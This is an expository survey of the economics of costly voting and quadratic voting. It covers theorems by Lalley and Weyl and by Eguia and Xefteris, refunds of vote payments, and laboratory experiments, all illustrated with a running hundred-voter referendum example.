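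Suresh Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. It estimates that poll taxes and literacy tests each lowered turnout by 8 to 22 per cent and raised the Democratic share of the vote by 1 to 7 per cent. The effect on turnout is large for a tax of a dollar or two a year, although early deadlines and the need to keep receipts added to the burden. It is also far smaller than the formula for the ceiling implies, because most people do not decide whether to vote by calculating the chance that their vote will be decisive.

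### When the cost of voting varies

Even a free vote takes some effort, and the amount varies between voters. Someone who lives beside the polling station can vote more easily than someone who has a shift to work. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, show that this variation can lead an ordinary majority vote to choose the side with the larger total value to voters.

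Suppose people's costs are spread evenly between zero and some highest cost, h, and have nothing to do with their views. A person votes if their cost is no more than Δp × V. The chance of this is

Δp × V/h,

as long as that figure is no greater than 1. Somebody who cares twice as much is twice as likely to vote. Adding up these chances for everyone on one side gives

expected votes = (Δp/h) × total value of that side.

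In the hundred-voter referendum, suppose the costs of voting range from 0 to 4 cents. Opponents vote if their cost is at most 1 cent, so a quarter of them, or 15, vote on average. Supporters vote if their cost is at most 2 cents, so half of them, or 20, vote on average. These averages are in the same ratio as the two sides' total values, $600 and $800. The proposal passes about 86 per cent of the time rather than always, because more opponents than usual may have low costs on the day.

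The costs must also vary widely enough. If the highest cost were 1.5 cents, all forty supporters would vote, and so would about forty of the sixty opponents. If the supporters cared even more, their side would gain no votes, because all of them would already be voting.

In Krishna and Morgan's model, voters work out Δp from the turnout they expect instead of taking it as fixed. If they expect 15 votes against and 20 in favor, an extra vote would change the odds by about 5 percentage points instead of 0.1, and voting costs would have to go as high as about $2 to produce the same turnout. The effect would be slightly larger for an opponent (5.1 points) than for a supporter (4.8). This is because an extra vote matters when the other votes are tied or its side is one vote behind, and the weaker side is more often one vote behind.

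This "underdog effect" reduces the stronger side's lead but can't reverse it. If supporters had the larger total value but expected fewer votes than their opponents, each supporter's vote would be more likely to decide the result than an opponent's. With more value at stake and more influence per vote, supporters would then cast more votes than opponents, which contradicts the assumption that they expected fewer.

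In a large election, voting costs don't have to be evenly distributed. As the electorate grows, Δp falls towards zero, and only people with almost no cost still vote. Nearly any distribution of costs that starts at zero is close to even over such a narrow range. Turnout shrinks as a share of the electorate, but the number of voters keeps growing, so chance has less effect on the result. Krishna and Morgan's extreme case has 90 per cent of people on one side. If the other 10 per cent care more than nine times as much, they turn out at more than nine times the rate and win. A common fee has the opposite effect because it leaves nobody with a cost close to zero.

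This holds only for a simple majority. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, its supporters must have four times their opponents' total value to win a large election. They need twice as many votes, and in a close contest each opposing vote is about twice as likely to be decisive, which leads more opponents to vote. In the example, supporters would need $2,400 in total value but have $800.

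Krishna and Morgan's *Overcoming Ideological Bias in Elections* (2011) applies similar reasoning to candidates who differ in ideology and competence. If voting is compulsory, the candidate with the majority's ideology wins, even when the other would be better for society. If voting is voluntary and costly, the candidate who is better for society wins when the electorate is large.

### Where the result breaks down

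The theorem in the 2012 draft covers every large election in the model. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015) allow much more uncertainty about how many people are eligible to vote, and they guarantee the result only under certain conditions on the distributions. They show that without those conditions, the side with the smaller total value can win.

Voting costs that differ between the two sides distort the result more obviously. If the opponents' costs ranged only up to 2 cents, perhaps because more of them are retired, half of them would vote, and they would beat the supporters by 30 to 20. Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, report a result by Campbell that in a large election the side with the more favourable costs wins almost certainly, whatever the majority prefers.

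A minimum cost above zero is just as harmful, and any fee creates one. Suppose the organiser adds half a cent to everyone's cost of voting. An opponent now votes only if their other costs are at most half a cent, and a supporter only if theirs are at most 1.5 cents. Expected votes fall to 7.5 against and 15 in favour, a ratio of two to one, although the total values are in a ratio of four to three. If there were a hundred opponents instead of sixty, their total value would be larger than the supporters', at $1,000 against $800. Opponents would lead by 25 expected votes to 20 without the fee, but trail by 12.5 to 15 with it. Eguia and Xefteris report that Krishna and Morgan's remedy is for the organiser to bear the fixed part of the cost, so that the lowest cost is zero again.

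An organiser could also draw each voter's fee at random, from 0 to 4 cents in the example, so that fees vary independently of people's views. But two neighbours with the same opinion might then face very different fees, and the organiser would still have to set the maximum fee above what a vote is worth to the keenest voter.

The result also depends on people voting only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Anyone who votes out of duty counts once, however much they care, and if everyone voted out of duty, the vote would be 60 to 40 again. Real turnout probably reflects strength of feeling to some extent, but much less than the theorem implies. Everyday voting costs have the advantage of being mostly time. An hour in a queue does not favour the rich the way a dollar fee does, although it is harder on people who can't leave work.

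### Voluntary or compulsory

A government can also charge people for not voting. Kansas City charged men $2.50 if they failed to vote in its general election, until Missouri's Supreme Court struck this down in 1896. Australia made voting compulsory in 1924 after turnout dropped below 60 per cent. Krasa and Polborn put the Australian fine at $15 and turnout at above 90 per cent. They treat such a fine as a subsidy for voting, because both change the choice between voting and staying at home in the same way.

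Tilman Börgers argued against compulsory voting in *Costly Voting* (2004). In his model, everyone cares equally about the result and is equally likely to favour either side, and only the cost of voting varies. As Chakravarty and colleagues summarise it, compulsory voting uses everybody's opinion but has the highest cost, while picking a winner at random avoids that cost but ignores everyone's opinion. Voluntary voting does better than either because the people who vote are those with low voting costs.

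Krasa and Polborn explain why Börgers's voters turn out too much even when voting is voluntary. People deciding whether to vote ignore the effect on everyone else. If an extra vote breaks a tie, it helps as many of the other voters as it hurts. If it turns a one-vote defeat into a tie, the voters who lose a certain win outnumber those who gain a chance of winning. An extra vote therefore does slight harm to others on average, and compulsory voting adds to that harm.

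Krasa and Polborn then drop the assumption that the two sides have equal support. The larger side usually has an even bigger majority among non-voters, because members of the smaller side turn out at a higher rate. A vote from the larger side therefore helps more non-voters than it hurts. In their example with 20 citizens and voting costs between 1 and 5 per cent of V, everybody votes if opinion is close to evenly split. When support for one side reaches about 60 per cent, a few people begin to abstain, and a subsidy does slight harm. At higher levels of support, the subsidy is beneficial.

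In Krasa and Polborn's model, the best subsidy for a very large electorate equals the lowest voting cost that anyone faces. Krishna and Morgan would use the same subsidy to restore a minimum cost of zero. It falls well short of making everybody vote. Compulsory voting is harder to defend if some people care more than others, a possibility that Krasa and Polborn's model excludes. In the hundred-voter referendum, compulsion turns an expected 20-to-15 win for the side with more at stake into a 60-to-40 loss. Grüner and Tröger (2018), in *Linear voting rules*, also find that voluntary participation can raise welfare, under rules that weight votes for the two options differently.

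### The case for one free vote

A designer may still prefer to give everyone one vote and make it as easy to use as possible. With two options, nobody can gain by voting against their own side, so voters can vote sincerely without estimating Δp. The organiser doesn't need to estimate V. Nobody pays, so there is no money to waste or return. The organiser must, however, stop people from registering twice.

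Drexl and Kleiner, in *Why Voting?*, turn these practical merits into a theorem. They ask how a group should decide on a proposal if payments are possible, and they consider every rule that meets four requirements:

- Reporting one's true value is the best choice whatever the others report.
- The decision does not depend on the voters' identities.
- The group never needs money from outside.
- Nobody does worse by taking part than by abstaining.

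The planner treats voters' values as independent draws from a known distribution and counts any money that leaves the group as a loss.

A rule that responds to strength of feeling has to charge people whose reports change the result, because otherwise everyone would exaggerate. Under these requirements, the money can't be refunded. A voter's refund can't depend on their own report, or they would have a reason to misreport. But whatever the others report, the voter could make some report that leaves nobody decisive. Nobody would then pay, so there would be no money for refunds and the voter's refund would have to be zero. Because the refund can't depend on the voter's report, it must be zero whatever they report.

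Better decisions therefore cost the group money. Drexl and Kleiner show that this cost is too high if the distribution of values has "increasing hazard rates", as the uniform, normal and exponential distributions do. The best rule is then a vote with no payments and a suitable threshold. In their two-person example, each person's value for the proposal is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3. Perfect decisions would be worth 1 on average. The pivotal mechanism, under which people pay for the harm their report does to others, always produces the right decision, but the payments reduce the gain to 0.5. A vote that requires unanimity sometimes produces the wrong decision but leaves a gain of 0.75.

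The best threshold is not always half. In a group of n people, the number of votes a proposal should need is

n × (average loss per opponent)/(average loss per opponent + average gain per supporter),

rounded up. An organiser who expected losses of $10 and gains of $20 in the hundred-voter referendum would get 100 × 10/30, or 34 votes. The forty supporters would then win without paying anything. But this organiser has to know in advance that supporters care twice as much. One who expects both sides to care equally sets the threshold at 50, and the proposal fails.

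The theorem depends heavily on the first two requirements. The group can sometimes do better if it leaves one member out of the decision and gives that person the payments. With four people and the same range of values, this scheme yields about 1.22 on average, against 1.125 for the best vote. If truthful reporting only has to be best on average, given what people expect of each other, known mechanisms make perfect decisions without losing money. The theorem also doesn't cover a schedule of vote prices, because the best number of votes to buy depends on what the buyer expects others to do.

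The condition on hazard rates also excludes distributions in which a few people care enormously. If hazard rates fall instead of rising, the pivotal mechanism is the best of the rules that Drexl and Kleiner consider. Their theorem is therefore only a partial answer to the usual objection that majority rule lets people who care little outvote a minority who care a lot.

Adjusting the threshold helps only if the organiser knows which side feels more strongly. Drexl and Kleiner consider two possible situations with the same expected number of supporters. In one the supporters have more at stake in total, and in the other the opponents do. The expected vote count is the same in both, so any threshold gives the wrong result in one of them. In a large enough group, the pivotal mechanism does better than any vote. In the hundred-voter referendum, a threshold of 34 correctly passes the proposal,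 but it would also pass one that gave forty people $20 each and cost the other sixty $1,000 each.

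## A price that rises in equal steps

Under a flat price, a voter who finds one vote worth buying has no reason to stop, and under the single-vote rule nobody can go on to a second. If each vote costs a little more than the one before, every voter has a stopping point, and people with more at stake reach it later. Suppose the increase is always the same, so that the i-th vote costs

c(i) = c × i.

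The buyer's rule is to take the i-th vote as long as Δp × V is at least c × i. Purchases therefore stop at

i = Δp × V/c,

rounded down to a whole number. Apart from the rounding, somebody who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes.

In the hundred-voter referendum, suppose each voter's first vote costs 0.1 cents and each further vote costs 0.1 cents more than the last. Voters buy until the price reaches what another vote is worth to them, which is 1 cent for an opponent and 2 cents for a supporter, so an opponent buys ten votes and a supporter buys twenty.

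| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Votes bought by each | 10 | 20 |
| Price of the last vote | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Total cost to each | 5.5 cents | 21 cents |
| Votes bought by the whole side | 600 | 800 |
| Total value of the whole side | $600 | $800 |

The proposal passes, and the two sides' votes are in the same ratio as their total values.

The total cost of i votes is c × (1 + 2 + … + i). Writing the same sum backwards underneath gives i columns that each add up to i + 1, so the sum is half of i × (i + 1), and

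C(i) = c × i(i + 1)/2.

For ten votes this is 0.1 × 55, or 5.5 cents. When i is large, the formula is close to c × i²/2, hence the name "quadratic". Doubling the votes from ten to twenty nearly quadruples the total cost.

This organiser doesn't need to know anybody's value or the pivotality, whereas the seller of flat-price votes had to find a price between 1 and 2 cents. A step of 0.05 cents would double everyone's purchases, and the proposal would pass by 1,600 to 1,200. Landsburg makes the same point about multiplying the whole schedule by ten, but writes in the blog post that everyone would buy a hundredth as many votes for the same money. They would actually buy a tenth as many votes for a tenth of the money.

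The step has to be small because rounding can distort the result. With a step of 0.6 cents, an opponent would buy one vote and a supporter three. A hundred opponents would then lose by 100 votes to 120, even though their total value was larger, at $1,000 to $800. Selling fractions of a vote solves this. Landsburg's version charges $1 for one vote, $4 for two, $9 for three and a penny for a tenth of a vote. Successive whole votes then cost $1, $3, $5 and $7, so the price still rises in equal steps but starts at half a step. The total cost is exactly the square of the votes bought, and a buyer of whole votes rounds to the nearest number instead of always rounding down. If prices were 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 cents and so on, the original hundred voters would buy the same votes as before, with each opponent paying 5 cents and each supporter 20.

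Barontini also runs the derivation in reverse. Suppose the designer wants every voter to stop at K × V votes, for some constant K. A voter stops where the price reaches Δp × V, so the price of vote number K × V must be Δp × V. If i = K × V, then c(i) = (Δp/K) × i, so the price rises in equal steps. The designer can choose only the size of the steps.

### Why no other schedule always works

Lalley and Weyl stated this as a theorem in 2018. It covers schedules that let voters buy any fraction of a vote, charge the same for votes on either side, and have a total cost that rises smoothly and ever more steeply. If all voters are price-takers, C(x) = k × x², where k is any positive number, is the only such schedule under which the side with the larger total value always wins. The proof is in *An Online Appendix to "Quadratic Voting"* (Lalley and Weyl, 2017).

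One direction takes a line. At x votes, the quadratic schedule charges 2k × x for each further vote, so a voter stops at

x = Δp × V/(2k).

The factor Δp/(2k) is the same for everyone, so each side's votes equal its total value times this factor. The side with more total value therefore has more votes.

In the other direction, if any schedule on the list makes purchases proportional to value, the price of a further vote must be proportional to the votes already held, and adding up those prices gives k × x². So on any schedule that isn't quadratic, some pair of voters must buy votes in a ratio that differs from the ratio of their values. Lalley and Weyl build an electorate from many copies of those two voters, with all the copies of one opposing all the copies of the other.

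Suppose a voter with $10 at stake buys 10 votes, and a voter with $20 at stake buys 30 instead of 20. Thirteen $10 voters then lose to six $20 voters by 130 votes to 180, even though the $10 voters have more at stake in total, $130 against $120. If each $20 voter buys too few votes, say 15, then eleven $10 voters beat six $20 voters by 110 votes to 90, even though the $10 voters have less at stake, $110 against $120.

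To generalize the first case, let r be the ratio of the two values (here 2), and let d be the fraction by which the keen voter's purchase exceeds a proportional one (here 0.5, because 30 votes is 50% more than 20). The electorate needs more than 2r(1 + d)/d mild voters, here more than 12, and just under 1/r times as many keen ones. A nearly quadratic schedule needs a bigger electorate to go wrong. If the $20 voter bought 20.2 votes, d would be 0.01, and the example would need 405 mild voters against 202 keen ones.

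"Always" here covers every number of voters, every list of values and every level of pivotality. Other rules choose correctly in many electorates. A flat price of 1.5 cents does so in the hundred-voter referendum, and majority rule does so whenever the two sides care equally on average. The theorem proves that these rules sometimes choose wrongly, but it doesn't measure how often they do or how much value is lost. In the electorates used in the proof, the two totals never differ by more than one keen voter's value. When the thirteen lose to the six, the group forgoes $10 out of $250 at stake.

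### What price-taking assumes

The theorem also depends on price-taking, an assumption Lalley and Weyl credit to Dennis Mueller and Charles Laine, who used it in the 1970s. In a 2015 draft, Lalley and Weyl defend it as follows. An extra vote matters only if the rest of the ballot is close to a tie. In a large electorate, hardly anyone has much influence on who wins, and a person with little influence on who wins can't much change the chance of a tie either. The assumption is more plausible with a rising price than with a flat one because purchases stay small, and a supporter's twenty votes shift the odds by only two percentage points.

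The assumption that all voters agree on Δp is less plausible. Each person buys votes in proportion to V times their own estimate of Δp. If the supporters thought their cause was hopeless and estimated Δp at 0.0005, each would buy ten votes, and the proposal would lose by 400 votes to 600. It fails whenever the supporters' estimate is below three-quarters of the opponents'.

Even when price-taking holds, the schedule adds up voters' willingness to pay, which is biased towards the rich. Lalley and Weyl's model avoids this bias by having voters pay in credits that society has distributed fairly.

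### Paying for the harm to others

An older argument for a rising price starts from the people on the losing side. In 1961 William Vickrey described an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is the amount the runner-up loses by going without the item. Bidders then have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) traces quadratic voting back to this auction. Both rest on the principle that people make efficient choices when they bear the cost those choices impose on everyone else.

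Edward Clarke applied the principle to public decisions in 1971, and Theodore Groves generalised it. Under Clarke's rule, the pivotal mechanism that Drexl and Kleiner examined, anyone whose reported value changes the result pays the margin by which the other side would otherwise have won. In the hundred-voter referendum nobody would pay, because the supporters would still lead by $780 to $600 if one of them stayed at home.

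In 1979 Arrow, and separately d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, proposed the "expected externality" mechanism, which charges people for the harm they can expect their report to do to others, whether or not it changes the outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this can lead directly to a price that rises in equal steps.

Suppose one vote stands for $1 of reported value, and the other voters' lead, for or against, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being any given whole number of dollars close to zero. A voter's tenth vote changes the result only if the others are $10 ahead on the opposite side (counting a tie as a win). The others then lose $10 on balance, so the average harm from the tenth vote is a thousandth of $10, or 1 cent. The twentieth vote overturns a lead of $20, so its average harm is 2 cents. In general, the i-th vote does 0.1 × i cents of harm on average, which is the price in the example,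 so later votes cost more because they overturn larger leads.

Goeree and Zhang (2016) derive the general version in *One Man, One Bid*. The expected-externality payment is usually a complicated function of everybody's bids and the distribution of values. As the electorate grows, it simplifies to a constant times the square of the bid, and each voter does best by bidding their true value. To set the constant, the organiser must know the number of voters and how widely their values vary. Tideman and Plassmann point out that Lalley and Weyl's scheme doesn't need this information, because it requires votes only to be proportional to values, not equal to them.

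The argument from harm also applies in fewer cases than the theorem, because it assumes that the others are as likely to lead by $20 as by $10 or by nothing. Goeree and Zhang derive this from the assumption that neither side is the favourite in advance. Lalley and Weyl observe that when one side is expected to lead, the expected-externality payment in a large electorate is nothing like quadratic, so the case for quadratic prices then depends on price-taking alone.

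Weyl circulated the scheme in February 2012 under the name "quadratic vote buying". Goeree and Zhang reached it independently in *Electoral Design*, a draft dated July 2012. Groves and John Ledyard had already used a quadratic charge in 1977 to decide how much of a public good to provide, in a model where everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Lalley and Weyl note that many other charges also work under that assumption, so the 1977 result doesn't show that the charge has to be quadratic.

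In an unpublished paper from about 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed giving each citizen a fixed number of points to spend on changing the government's plans for several public goods at once. A citizen spends x² points to move one quantity by x units, and the government revises its plan until the requests for more and for less cancel out. Hylland and Zeckhauser showed that only this quadratic pricing leads to an efficient plan, if efficiency means the best outcome measured in points. Their scheme works for quantities that can change gradually, such as the size of a budget. Lalley and Weyl extended the reasoning to yes-or-no decisions.

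### What happens to the money

The hundred voters pay $11.70 in total. Lalley and Weyl would return all of it, and they suggest giving each voter an equal share of what the others paid. An opponent then pays 5.5 cents and gets back 11.8 cents, while a supporter pays 21 cents and gets back 11.6 cents. A voter's purchases change the other voters' refunds but not their own, so the refund gives nobody a reason to buy more or fewer votes.

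An organiser could also divide the whole pot equally among the voters. With a hundred voters, each would recover a hundredth of their own payment, which works like a 1 per cent discount on every vote. Everyone would buy about 1 per cent more votes, in the same proportions as before. With a million voters, the discount would be one part in a million.

Clarke's payments are harder to return, because a voter who expected a share of the money could misreport to make more of the others pay. On a quadratic schedule, a voter's bill depends only on the votes they buy, so a price-taking voter can't do this.

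The refund moves money from people who buy many votes to people who buy few. Goeree and Zhang describe this as compensation for the losers and prove that, in a large electorate, voters of almost every type do better than under majority rule. Voters with little at stake gain mainly from refunds, while those with a lot at stake gain mainly from influence. Voters whose value equals the standard deviation neither gain nor lose.

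But these gains are averages for a voter who is equally likely to be on either side, so the losers of a particular vote can still end up worse off. Each opponent in the example gains 6.3 cents on the votes but loses $10 on the proposal.

### Laboratory tests

Goeree and Zhang tested the scheme on 250 people at the University of Zürich and the neighbouring ETH, in ten groups of three and twenty groups of eleven. In every round, the computer randomly assigned each participant one of two options and a value of 10 points (three times in four) or 70 points (one time in four). Participants gained that amount if their option won and lost it otherwise. They could buy up to ten whole votes, and each received the average of the others' payments as a refund. In the groups of three and half of the groups of eleven, x votes cost 2x²/3 points. The other groups of eleven paid half as much.

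For twenty rounds, everybody took part in both a quadratic vote and an ordinary majority vote. Each group then chose one of the two methods by majority vote and used it for another twenty rounds. The table shows the results for groups that chose quadratic voting. Efficiency is the share of the maximum possible points that a group earned from its decisions.

| | Groups of 3, high price | Groups of 11, high price | Groups of 11, low price |
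|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted votes, 10-point and 70-point voters | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 7 |
| Average votes bought | 1.6 and 4.4 | 1.7 and 5.2 | 2.3 and 5.8 |
| Efficiency of quadratic voting | 93.0% | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Efficiency of an error-free majority vote | 78.6% | 71.2% | 71.0% |

The figures for majority voting are calculations, because only two of the twenty larger groups chose it. They are fair to majority rule, since participants who used it voted against their own side less than 1 per cent of the time. Self-selection doesn't seem to explain the difference in efficiency, because quadratic voting was also significantly more efficient in the first twenty rounds, when every group used both methods.

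Purchases were far from proportional to stakes. A participant with seven times as much at stake bought only about two and a half to three times as many votes. Lalley and Weyl's summary of the laboratory evidence, that votes are "generally linearly proportional to values with some noise", overstates how proportional they were in this experiment.

At the high price, both kinds of participant spent roughly the same share of their value on votes. People who spend a fixed share buy votes in proportion to the square root of their value, so someone with seven times the value buys about 2.6 times as many votes. The same behavior would reverse the result of the hundred-voter referendum. If opponents still bought ten votes each, supporters would buy about fourteen, and the proposal would fail by about 566 votes to 600.

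Part of the shortfall may come from the design. The best purchase for a 10-point participant was a single vote, so these participants had much more room to buy too many votes than too few. Goeree and Zhang can reproduce most of the pattern with a model in which people make random mistakes and overestimate a small chance of being decisive.

Decisions were good despite this because even a ratio of two and a half is often enough for a keen minority to win. The difficult rounds were those in which the larger group had less at stake. Majority rule gets all of these wrong, scoring minus 100 per cent. Quadratic voting scored 55 per cent at the high price and 43 per cent at the low one, so it made many mistakes too. In the other rounds it scored above 90 per cent.

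The gains were less widely shared than the theory predicts. The 10-point participants did better under quadratic voting than under majority voting in every treatment. The 70-point participants also did better in groups of three, but in groups of eleven they did no better at the low price and worse at the high one, because the others bought so many votes. Eighteen of the twenty groups of eleven nevertheless chose quadratic voting, compared with four of the ten groups of three. Some participants complained that people could buy no votes and still collect a refund, which is more noticeable in a group of three.

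Cárdenas, Mantilla and Zárate ran a classroom experiment in 2014 that used tickets in a raffle for a Colombian national football shirt as currency. Lalley and Weyl cite it alongside the Zürich results as evidence that quadratic voting comes much closer to the best outcome than majority rule does. According to Goeree and Zhang, however, the experiment produced only two independent observations, which Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledged were too few to test efficiency.

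*A Study of Quadratic Voting* (Liang 2021) reports a later experiment that was deliberately designed as a harder case. Participants recruited online voted in groups of three, made up of one official and two taxpayers, on whether to audit the government. Only the official knew whether there was an opportunity for corruption. If there was, an audit would protect the taxpayers, and otherwise it would be a waste. Taxpayers who are unsure buy votes according to the average benefit they expect, so they buy too few when corruption is possible, which is when the official has most reason to buy votes against the audit. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out this problem, because quadratic prices add up what voters believe is at stake for them, and some of those beliefs are wrong.

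In theory, majority voting should have done better than quadratic voting, but the two methods were about equally efficient. Six of the nine groups then chose majority voting. Quadratic voting did better than predicted because some officials bought few votes against audits that would cost them money, or even voted in favour. The groups stayed together for many rounds and saw the vote totals after each one, so these officials may have been hoping for favours in return. Officials in a large, anonymous referendum would not have that reason to hold back.

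## Steeper and shallower price schedules

A designer may not want influence to be exactly proportional to value. Someone who broadly trusts the head count, but worries about minorities with a lot at stake, might want a supporter who values the outcome twice as much as an opponent to have more influence than one opponent but less than two. A schedule does this if the price of each additional vote rises by increasing amounts instead of in equal steps.

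Suppose that x votes cost

C(x) = k × x^κ,

where k is any positive amount of money and κ, the cost elasticity, is greater than 1. Buying 1 per cent more votes then adds about κ per cent to the bill. If voters can buy fractions of a vote, someone who holds x votes pays kκ × x^(κ − 1) per vote for a little more. A price-taking voter stops where this equals Δp × V, which gives

x = (Δp × V/(kκ))^ρ, with ρ = 1/(κ − 1).

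Voters differ only in their value V, so the votes they buy are proportional to V^ρ. The quadratic schedule has κ = 2 and ρ = 1, so purchases are proportional to value.

In the hundred-voter referendum, an opponent stops buying votes when the price reaches 1 cent, and a supporter stops when it reaches 2 cents. If κ is 1.5, the price grows in proportion to the square root of the votes held, so a supporter buys four times as many votes as an opponent. If κ is 3, the price grows in proportion to the square of the votes held, so a supporter buys only 1.41 times as many. In the table, the organiser sets k on each schedule so that an opponent buys exactly one vote.

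| κ | ρ | Votes per supporter | Bill per opponent | Bill per supporter | Votes against | Votes for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 cents | 5.33 cents | 60 | 160 | Passes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 cents | 2.00 cents | 60 | 80 | Passes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.33 cents | 0.94 cents | 60 | 56.6 | Fails |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.26 | 0.25 cents | 0.63 cents | 60 | 50.4 | Fails |

Supporters win if 40 × 2^ρ is more than 60. That requires ρ to be above 0.585, so the result switches when κ is about 2.71. In general, if one side is m times as large and each member of the other side has r times as much at stake, the result switches at κ = 1 + ln r/ln m. In an example from Eguia and Xefteris, a quarter of the voters would each pay ten times as much as each of the rest, and that quarter wins if κ is below 3.1.

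The cubic schedule's result is a mistake only if the designer wants to maximise total value. A designer who would rather compare the sums of the square roots of the values should choose κ = 3.

Steep schedules also favour interests that many people share. Suppose the opponents' $600 of value belonged to twelve people with $50 each instead of sixty with $10. They would still buy 60 votes on the quadratic schedule, but they would buy 300 if κ were 1.5 and only 27 if it were 3. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found the same dividing line in lobbying. Mancur Olson had argued that small groups lobby more effectively, partly because each member gets a bigger share of the prize. Esteban and Ray show that when the cost elasticity of lobbying is above 2, larger groups are more likely to win, even if the prize is money that the members have to split. At lower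 elasticities, a larger group has the advantage only if enough of the prize is something that all its members can enjoy at once.

Under this formula, a voter who spends M dollars gets (M/k)^(1/κ) votes. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proposes a similar rule for people who hold a blockchain's coins, with votes equal to stake^γ for some γ between 0 and 1. Compared with one vote per coin, this raises the smallest holder's share of the votes and lowers the largest holder's. The exponent γ corresponds to 1/κ rather than to ρ, because a coin holder's stake is fixed beforehand, whereas a voter in a priced referendum chooses how much to spend.

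### The two ends of the family

As κ falls towards 1, ρ grows without limit. At κ = 1.1 it is 10, and a supporter buys 1,024 votes for every one that an opponent buys. At κ = 1.01 it is 100, and one voter with $11 at stake outvotes more than 13,000 voters who each have $10 at stake. These figures assume price-taking, although purchases that large would change the odds long before the voter finished buying. They still show how Lalley and Weyl arrive at a "dictatorship of the most intense voter".

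At the other end, a very large κ makes anything less than one vote almost free and anything more almost unaffordable. With κ = 100 and k = $1, 0.9 votes cost less than a hundredth of a cent, and 1.1 votes cost nearly $14,000. In the hundred-voter referendum, each opponent buys 0.911 votes for about a hundredth of a cent, and each supporter buys 0.918 for about two-hundredths. The proposal fails by 54.7 votes to 36.7, which is close to the result of an ordinary referendum with free voting.

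### What happens in a large electorate

These results treat Δp as one fixed number. Eguia and Xefteris instead let voters work out their own pivotality from what they expect others to do. In their model, each voter knows their own wealth and how much they care about the outcome. They don't know this about anyone else, but everybody knows how wealth and concern are distributed in the population. Richer people may care more or less than poorer ones. The organiser need not know the distribution, and shares each voter's payment equally among all the others.

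The side with more votes is likely to win but not certain to, perhaps because of errors in the count, and its chance approaches certainty as its lead grows. The schedule has to meet these conditions:

- Votes for either side cost the same.
- Buying nothing is free, and buying more always costs more, with no upper limit on the total.
- The price per vote of a tiny purchase is close to zero.
- The schedule is smooth, and as purchases shrink towards zero its cost elasticity approaches a finite number greater than 1.

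In the theorem, κ is this last number, so the schedule need not be a power of x. Eguia and Xefteris prove that if each voter's willingness to pay is raised to the power ρ = 1/(κ − 1) and the results are added up for each side, the side with the larger sum wins with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows. This holds for almost every distribution of wealth and concern, and the only exceptions are those in which the two sides' sums are equal on average. No schedule that meets the conditions can produce any other rule.

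The proof first shows by contradiction that pivotality falls to zero as the electorate grows. If it didn't, everyone with a stake in the outcome would keep buying a substantial number of votes, however large the electorate became. The vote total would then vary so much between possible electorates that a close result would hardly ever occur, and pivotality would fall to zero.

Since a vote is worth less and less, purchases shrink towards zero, and each voter's purchase barely changes their chance of being decisive. Any two voters therefore have almost the same chance. Price-taking, which Lalley and Weyl's uniqueness theorem assumes, is derived here. So if one voter is willing to pay twice as much as another, the price at which that voter stops buying is also twice as high.

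For very small purchases, any schedule that meets the conditions behaves like a power of x, in the sense that doubling a purchase multiplies the price of a further vote by about 2^(κ − 1). So a voter willing to pay twice as much buys about 2^ρ times as many votes. As the electorate grows, each purchase shrinks, but more slowly than the number of voters rises, so the winning side's lead becomes too large for chance to overturn.

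The argument holds only if voters' preferences are independent of one another. If people who favour a proposal take their own opinion as a sign that others favour it too, supporters and opponents will expect different margins and disagree about Δp, which distorts the result.

A designer can also favour the status quo by selling votes against change at a discount. In Eguia and Xefteris's extension of the theorem, charging one side a fraction β of the normal price has the same effect as dividing that side's willingness to pay by β. On a quadratic schedule, if opponents pay half price, supporters' total value must be twice that of opponents for a proposal to pass. In the hundred-voter referendum, any discount of more than 25 per cent for opponents would defeat the proposal.

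### Only the price of small purchases matters

According to the theorem, two schedules with the same elasticity near zero lead to the same decisions in a large enough electorate, however much they differ elsewhere. Eguia and Xefteris illustrate this with a schedule that looks nothing like a quadratic one:

C(x) = (1 − cos x) × (3 − 2 ln x),

for purchases of up to two votes. After a tenth of a vote, the price of a little more is about 3.3 times the price on the schedule C(x) = x². After a hundredth of a vote it is 5.6 times as high, and the ratio goes on rising without limit as purchases get smaller. Yet the cost elasticity approaches 2, so the side with the larger total willingness to pay should still win.

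The elasticity approaches 2 very slowly as purchases shrink. It is about 1.74 at a tenth of a vote and 1.84 at a hundredth. If opponents in the hundred-voter referendum bought a hundredth of a vote each, supporters would buy about 2.4 times as much. If opponents bought a ten-thousandth, supporters would still buy about 2.2 times as much rather than twice as much.

Eguia and Xefteris tested both schedules on electorates of 10,000 or more, in which a quarter of the voters would gain about 10 from a proposal and the rest would lose about 1. The side with more at stake in total won more than 99.9 per cent of the time on the quadratic schedule and more than 99.5 per cent on the trigonometric one. Under majority rule it won less than 0.01 per cent of the time. This is an easy test for the trigonometric schedule, because its errors favour the side whose voters each care more, and here that side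 also had more than three times as much at stake in total.

Their online appendix has harder cases. A quarter of the voters again support a proposal, but each gains only 2 or 4 from it, and each opponent loses 1. The last two columns give the chance that the vote produces the result the theorem predicts.

| κ | Gain per supporter | Predicted result | 200 voters | 4,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
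| 1.5 | 2 | Passes | 68.7% | 91.5% |
| 1.5 | 4 | Passes | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 2 | Fails | 85.8% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 4 | Passes | 82.3% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 2 | Fails | 98.6% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 4 | Fails | 94.4% | 99.98% |

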